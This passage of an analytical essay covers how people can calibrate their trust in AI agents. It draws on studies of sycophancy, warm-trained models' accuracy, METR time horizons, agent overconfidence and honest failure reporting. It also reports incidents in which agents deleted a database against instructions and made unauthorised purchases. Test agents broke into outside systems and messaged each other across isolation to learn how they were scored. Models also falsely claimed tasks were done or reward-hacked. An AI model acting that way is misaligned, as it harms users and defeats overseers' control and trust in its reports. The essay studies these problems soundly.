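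The extra confidence in the model's integrity is especially worrying because a user who mistakes agreement for fairness is unlikely to look for another opinion. In research on personal conflicts that *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarises, sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced they were right. They also rated the AI as less biased.

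Users sometimes distrust flattery. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) tested the effects of compliments and agreement with 224 people. The assistant was either complimentary or neutral, and it either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own. Adapting its position made a complimentary assistant seem less authentic and reduced people's trust in it, but made a neutral assistant seem more authentic and increased their trust.

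Someone can enjoy a compliment and still doubt the advice that follows, so Sun's result is compatible with the early finding that people like a computer more when it flatters them. The result also suggests that makers can't prevent unearned trust by removing the compliments, since an assistant that quietly changes its answer to suit the user may gain more of that trust than one that lavishes praise.

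### Friendly models that make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that a friendly manner can change the content of a model's answers as well as their wording. They rewrote language models' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then tested the original and warm versions of the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

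On average, the warm models gave about 7 more wrong answers in every 100 than the original models. This was a large increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages for the four tasks were between 4.9 and 8.6 points, so the larger figures presumably describe particular models and conditions.

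The gap grew when the user seemed to need support. It reached about 12 points when the message expressed sadness, and 11 when it included a false belief. In the paper's example, someone says she is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that the models had picked up a human habit. People often avoid contradicting someone they want to comfort, so warm language and reluctance to correct others may occur together in the text from which models learn. Several checks support the view that warmth was responsible:

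- When they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

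*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also describes the effect of simply instructing two models to be warm. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other, though the effect was less consistent than with training.

The researchers used five models released in 2024 and trained them all for warmth in the same way. A company that trained for warmth and accuracy together might avoid much of the loss. The result is still a problem for users who choose an assistant by its published test scores, because those scores may hardly change when its answers to a sad or mistaken person get worse.

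The researchers measured the models' errors, not people's trust, so the study alone can't show that warmth causes overtrust, though other research suggests that it could. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which warmth increased trust more than competence did for human-like chatbots, while competence increased it more for machine-like ones. If training for warmth raises people's trust in a model while lowering its accuracy, people may trust it more than its accuracy warrants.

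### When warmth is worth having

The usual defence of friendly agents is that people tell them more and keep using them. This matters because a medical assistant can't give good advice about a symptom that an embarrassed user hasn't mentioned. Moon's text-only computer got people to reveal intimate information by giving them information about itself. Warmth might therefore make an agent more trustworthy by getting it better information. A user who gives up on a good agent because she finds it cold also loses its help.

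Whether greater disclosure makes up for a warm assistant's extra errors depends on how much more people disclose and how much less accurate the assistant is. In a hypothetical case, 100 people ask a neutral assistant about a symptom, and 60 of them mention everything relevant. If it advises 90% of those people correctly and 50% of the others, 74 people get good advice. A warm assistant might persuade 80 people to mention everything. If its accuracy is 7 points lower in both groups, 75 people get good advice, which is about the same. If its accuracy is 12 points lower, as it might be with sad users, the number falls to 70.

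Even if people follow more of an assistant's good advice, they may still trust it too much, since they might also follow more of its bad advice. Moon's participants became more willing to buy from the computer as well as to confide in it. Whether a 13% rise in people's intention to return is good or harmful likewise depends on whether the assistant was right or had merely agreed with them.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving people the same advice in a warm or a neutral manner for several weeks and varying how often it is right. If warmth helps without causing overtrust, people who get the warm version should disclose more and return more often, but accept no more of the wrong advice. Their trust should also fall as quickly as the neutral group's when the advice gets worse. The participants should include people who are upset and people who start with a false belief, because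 warm models made the most extra errors with them.

The researchers would also need to compare a model trained to be warm with its original version, because rewriting the same advice in two styles would miss any errors that the training introduced. The company behind a popular assistant is well placed to run such a trial because it can already see which users return, but it would still have to check whether the advice they received was right.

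## What calibration requires of the agent itself

A better display or a plainer manner helps a user only if the agent's behaviour is consistent enough for her to learn what to expect. The early researchers wrote mostly about the user's side of trust, but their advice implies four conditions for the agent. It should be steadily reliable in some field, be more confident when it is more likely to be right, do what she asked and no more, and report its failures.

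An agent can meet all four requirements without being very good at its job. If a mail agent files newsletters perfectly but misfiles half the scanned invoices, and it marks every scan as doubtful, its user will soon know which messages to handle herself.

### Reliability in a narrow field

Milewski and Lewis advised builders to make specialised agents for stable settings. Users quickly learn what to expect from such an agent because its next jobs resemble the ones they have already watched it do. Maxims handled only email, so after a month its user had seen most of the kinds of work it would ever do. But a user who has watched a general assistant write 20 good letters has learned little about how it will handle her tax return.

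METR measures how an agent's chance of success depends on the length of the task. Its "time horizon" is the task length, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed with a given probability. METR (2026) lists common misreadings of the measure, including the idea that it shows how long an agent can work alone. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is 1 hour 10 minutes. A user who wants the agent to succeed four times in five, rather than half the time, has to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

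Both horizons come from a single fitted curve, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^slope)*

The slope describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6 the two horizons imply a slope of about 0.6, which gives the other figures here:

| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success |
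|---|---:|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |

Success declines so gradually as tasks get longer that no task length separates the jobs she can safely hand over from the rest. If she needed 99% reliability, the curve implies she could hand over only tasks of up to about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method. The 19-second figure therefore mainly illustrates how flat the curve is.

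Some of the flatness is an artefact, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks and the curve has to flatten to fit those failures. When METR's analyst counted Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, so the gap shrank from tenfold to less than fivefold. Fitting other reasonable curves also narrowed the gap. But the failures on easy tasks did happen, and they are the kind most likely to surprise users, who reasonably assume that anyone who can do a hard job can do an easy one.

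An agent's reliability also varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Trust in such an agent is easier to calibrate than trust in one that has an even chance on every task, although both succeed about half the time.

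Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer a measure that captures the difference. They run each task several times and note the share of runs that succeed:

*consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × share of successful runs − 1)²*

An agent with an even chance of success on every task scores 0. One that follows GPT-5's pattern scores about 0.67, if its uncertain tasks are also even chances. Its user could in principle delegate the third of tasks it reliably completes, do the third it reliably fails herself, and check its work on the uncertain third. But she would have to know beforehand which group a task belongs to, and she can't tell that from its length.

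Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. They use reliability to mean properties such as consistency, which they try to measure separately from how often an agent succeeds. An agent can therefore fail far less often than earlier ones without scoring much higher on reliability, but users can infer hardly any more from its past success. In one test, the researchers reword a request without changing its meaning, because an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" may fail on "end my plan".

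A new version can make a user's knowledge of an agent's limits out of date. METR compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, released about three months earlier, on six public tasks that the older model didn't always solve. Success went from 0% to 100% on one task and from 0% to 83% on another, but stayed at 0% on a third. A user who had learned the limits of Opus 4.5 would have undertrusted Opus 4.6 on every task except the one that stayed at 0%.

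Nearly all these figures concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. General assistants, as usually sold, don't meet Milewski and Lewis's condition. A user can partly meet it by giving an assistant the same narrow job every week, at least until the model changes.

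### Confidence that tracks accuracy

Users could still easily judge when to trust an agent whose success varies this much if the agent could predict which jobs it was likely to get wrong. The MIT agents' tell-me and do-it thresholds depended on this ability. Users have trouble judging how confident current assistants are in their answers, and the model's own confidence is only a fair guide to its accuracy on single exam questions. It seems to be a worse guide on long tasks.

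*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks that required changes to about four files on average. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, or after reading the finished code. This second agent could look through the files but not run the tests.

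| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted after the work | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three agents were badly overconfident, and none could tell its successes from its failures much better than random guessing. Seeing the finished code didn't help and may have hurt, though with 100 tasks the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. In one example, the agent initially gave itself a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a patch that looked sensible, but the patch failed.

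Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced the overconfidence. Across the three models, the share of failed patches that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. On average, 72 of every 100 patches failed, so a user who accepted every patch rated at 70% or higher would have accepted about 52 failed patches with the ordinary question and 32 when the agent was asked to look for bugs. Looking for bugs more than doubled the cost, to 52 cents a task.

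For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug hunt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by the same amount. A statistical correction based on past results cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 without a bug hunt. A user with good records could do something similar by reading "73%" as "35%". She would then be right about the agent on average but, like Ana, still couldn't tell which patches to reject.

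She couldn't safely ask another company's model either. Before any work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. The average estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as far on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models instead became more overconfident as they worked. The two studies asked for the estimates in different ways, which may explain the disagreement. Barkan and colleagues' results were also a little more encouraging, since most of their models predicted success better than chance and some became less overconfident after failing.

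Part of the difficulty is deciding what an agent should be confident about halfway through a task. If it is 98% sure of each step and all 50 steps have to be right, its chance of finishing correctly is only 36%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines the target at every step as the chance that the whole task will succeed, given what has happened so far. It does not use the correctness of the current step as the target, because most long tasks can be completed well in many ways.

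That chance may be hard to estimate early on. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents doing long research tasks, concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure. The agents often abandoned a line of search, and their doubts about it may have little to do with the final answer. If this holds generally, a user can't rely on an agent's early warnings to decide when to step in.

The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested date from late 2025. Newer models solve more tasks, which alone could make them look better calibrated. If a model kept predicting 73% success while its actual success rate rose from 35% to 73%, its overconfidence would disappear, but it would be no better at identifying which tasks it had failed.

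### Doing only what the user asked

Patrick wrote that an agent must do what users ask, "and only what they ask". No agent can follow this rule literally. If a user asks for a flight to Athens without mentioning a seat, somebody still has to choose one. The rule makes more sense as a ban on actions that the user forbade or that the job plainly didn't call for.

Agents have broken even that weaker rule. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without getting the required confirmation.

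The 2026 cases were larger. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to work out how the evaluation scored them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

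In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

Most of these agents were working on security tests that already involved attacking something, with few people watching, so the cases can't show how often an assistant oversteps while booking a hotel. They do show that more capable agents aren't necessarily more obedient. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the previous model in the series, before its release and with some of its safeguards switched off. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain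 attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

A user can't easily learn how often her own agent oversteps. If it does so once in 1,000 jobs, she has about a 90% chance of seeing no overstep in 100 jobs. Even after that, she can't confidently rule out a rate as high as 3 in 100. She may also miss an overstep, because she usually looks at the result and not at how the agent got it.

A single safety score wouldn't help a user much. Rabanser and colleagues multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the breaches are, counting a minor breach as 0.25 and a grave one as 1. So an agent that commits minor breaches in 20% of its tasks gets the same score as one that commits grave breaches in 5%. They also leave the score out of their overall average, so that 99 harmless tasks don't make up for one catastrophe.

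The early researchers' answer doesn't depend on learning the agent's habits. *Toward Trustworthy Adjustable Autonomy in KAoS* bases trust on an agent's competence, its benevolence and how quickly and reliably people can correct it when things go wrong. *Making Agents Acceptable to People* (Bradshaw, 2003) calls for a technical structure that would guarantee control. In practice this means rules that people can tighten or relax and that other software enforces, like a spending limit that the bank applies whatever the agent tries to buy.

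I think this is still the best approach for ordinary users. The 2026 cases don't refute it, but they do make it more demanding. OpenAI's isolation of its agents was such a control, and it failed. As Castelfranchi and Falcone noted, someone who relies on a control has to trust it, and a more capable agent requires a stronger control.

### Admitting failure

In most delegated work, the user reads the agent's closing report first, and sometimes reads nothing else. If the agent reports success when it has failed, the user loses feedback she might have used to learn to trust it less.

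An agent's honesty about its failures can matter more than its skill. Suppose one agent completes 70 of 100 jobs and reports 28 of its 30 failures, while another completes 90 and reports none of its 10. The first leaves 2 failures hidden and the second leaves 10. If a reported failure takes the user an hour to fix and a hidden one eventually takes ten, she spends 48 hours fixing the first agent's failures and 100 fixing the second's.

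The study by Kaddour and colleagues is indirect evidence, because it didn't examine what the working agents told their users. But an agent that checks its own work in the same way, and thinks a failed patch has a 73% chance of being right, will tend to report success in good faith. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further and found that a later step would drop the new information again. It gave the fix a 25% chance, and the fix failed. Such false reports come from careless checking, and checking that actively looks for bugs would catch some of them.

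Other false claims of success have a worse cause. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that models trained to reason may learn to lie about having finished a task. In a large sample representing real ChatGPT conversations, it classed 4.8% of answers from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, and 2.1% of GPT-5's. When it removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI was judging its own products, and its definition of deception covers more than false claims of success. Still, the drop suggests that training can reduce the problem.

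Evaluators also check whether an agent's apparent successes are real. METR checks its test runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a passing score without really doing the task. It searches for them automatically and by hand, and several people review what it finds. Few users have the resources to check an agent's work this way.

### What the developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents about how their models should behave, and their stated aims include much of what the early researchers wanted. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and to be honest about what it did and didn't do. Anthropic also accepts that people will rely on Claude for things they can't check, as they rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia. It considers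 this reliance healthy only if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to that reliability. The second condition is close to what Lee and See meant by resolution.

OpenAI's Model Spec likewise requires an agent to keep to an agreed scope. On uncertainty, it ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

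The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers without a hedge. Suppose a confident right answer earns 10 points, a hedged right answer 8, declining to answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −6 and a confident wrong answer −14. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer confidently when its chance of being right is above 80%, hedge between 43% and 80%, and otherwise decline. If a confident wrong answer scores −7 instead, the ranking is the same, but the model should never hedge and should answer confidently whenever its chance is above 41%. Whoever trains the model has to set these values, directly or by example, and users can't work them out from the ranking.

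Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves. The breaches Anthropic disclosed in July involved models released after its constitution, which told them to stay within their authorisation. Opus 4.5's overconfidence is a less fair test, since that model came out two months before Anthropic published the constitution. The documents do provide a standard that outsiders can use to measure a model and that a company can use to decide whether to hold back its own, as OpenAI appears to have done with GPT-6.1 Astra.

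A company can instruct a model to admit uncertainty, but no document can ensure that the model is equally reliable at different tasks, such as writing letters and preparing tax returns.

### Maes's criticism

Pattie Maes, whose group built Maxims, thinks current developers are neglecting the user. She told Rogers in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* that she was still as optimistic as in the 1990s about what agents could do for people, but she called their engineers "extremely naive" about how people interact with computers. She thinks they optimise the engineering and give too little thought to human design. The agents remain easy to trick, and misplaced confidence leads people to trust answers they shouldn't. She thought such recklessness could even set off another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding.

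In 1995, thirty years before Operator made its unauthorised purchase, she told WIRED that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something its owner didn't want.

The measurements partly support her. Kaddour and colleagues made all three models less overconfident by changing only the question they asked, a design decision that required no new model. But a designer can't display knowledge that the agent lacks. When GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates barely separate good patches from bad ones, no interface can correct that, so the remedy has to come from the engineers she criticises.

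In MIT Media Lab's *Pattie Maes on designing AI that preserves human thinking*, Maes also warns that relying on assistants may improve people's performance in the short term while weakening their critical thinking. If she is right, trust could become harder to calibrate even as agents improve, because users would gradually lose the ability to check them.

### Better agents and outside tests

Some of these difficulties may shrink as agents improve. METR's 80% horizon was 32 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 six months later, and 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Trusting everything an agent does is a serious mistake if it fails half the time. If it fails once in 200 jobs and no single failure does much harm, that trust is hardly a mistake, and the user has little need to tell the agent's good work from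 its bad.

That argument works for a user who keeps delegating the same jobs, but people tend to hand over harder work as agents get better. A programmer who gave Opus 4.6 tasks of about an hour and gives its successor three-hour tasks will still see one in five fail, and each failure will waste more work and take longer to find.

Outside evaluation is the more promising of the two ways to calibrate trust in general agents. METR runs each of its tasks about six times, and the people who tested Astra's obedience could count oversteps that no single user would have seen. Buyers of cars and medicines already rely on tests like these instead of learning everything from experience.

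The tests don't yet cover much of what ordinary people delegate. METR's set has only about 230 tasks, nearly all technical and self-contained, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. METR usually takes one to two weeks to finish an evaluation after starting it, and it skips some models. When METR published the Mythos result, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

A user or a small firm could fill part of the gap with a private test. An accountant might keep 30 finished jobs whose correct results she knows, and give them to the assistant again whenever the maker changes the model. Thirty jobs are too few to reveal a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, but they would probably reveal a fall to 60%, which would mean about 18 correct results instead of 27. She could also count how many of the failures the assistant had reported as successes.
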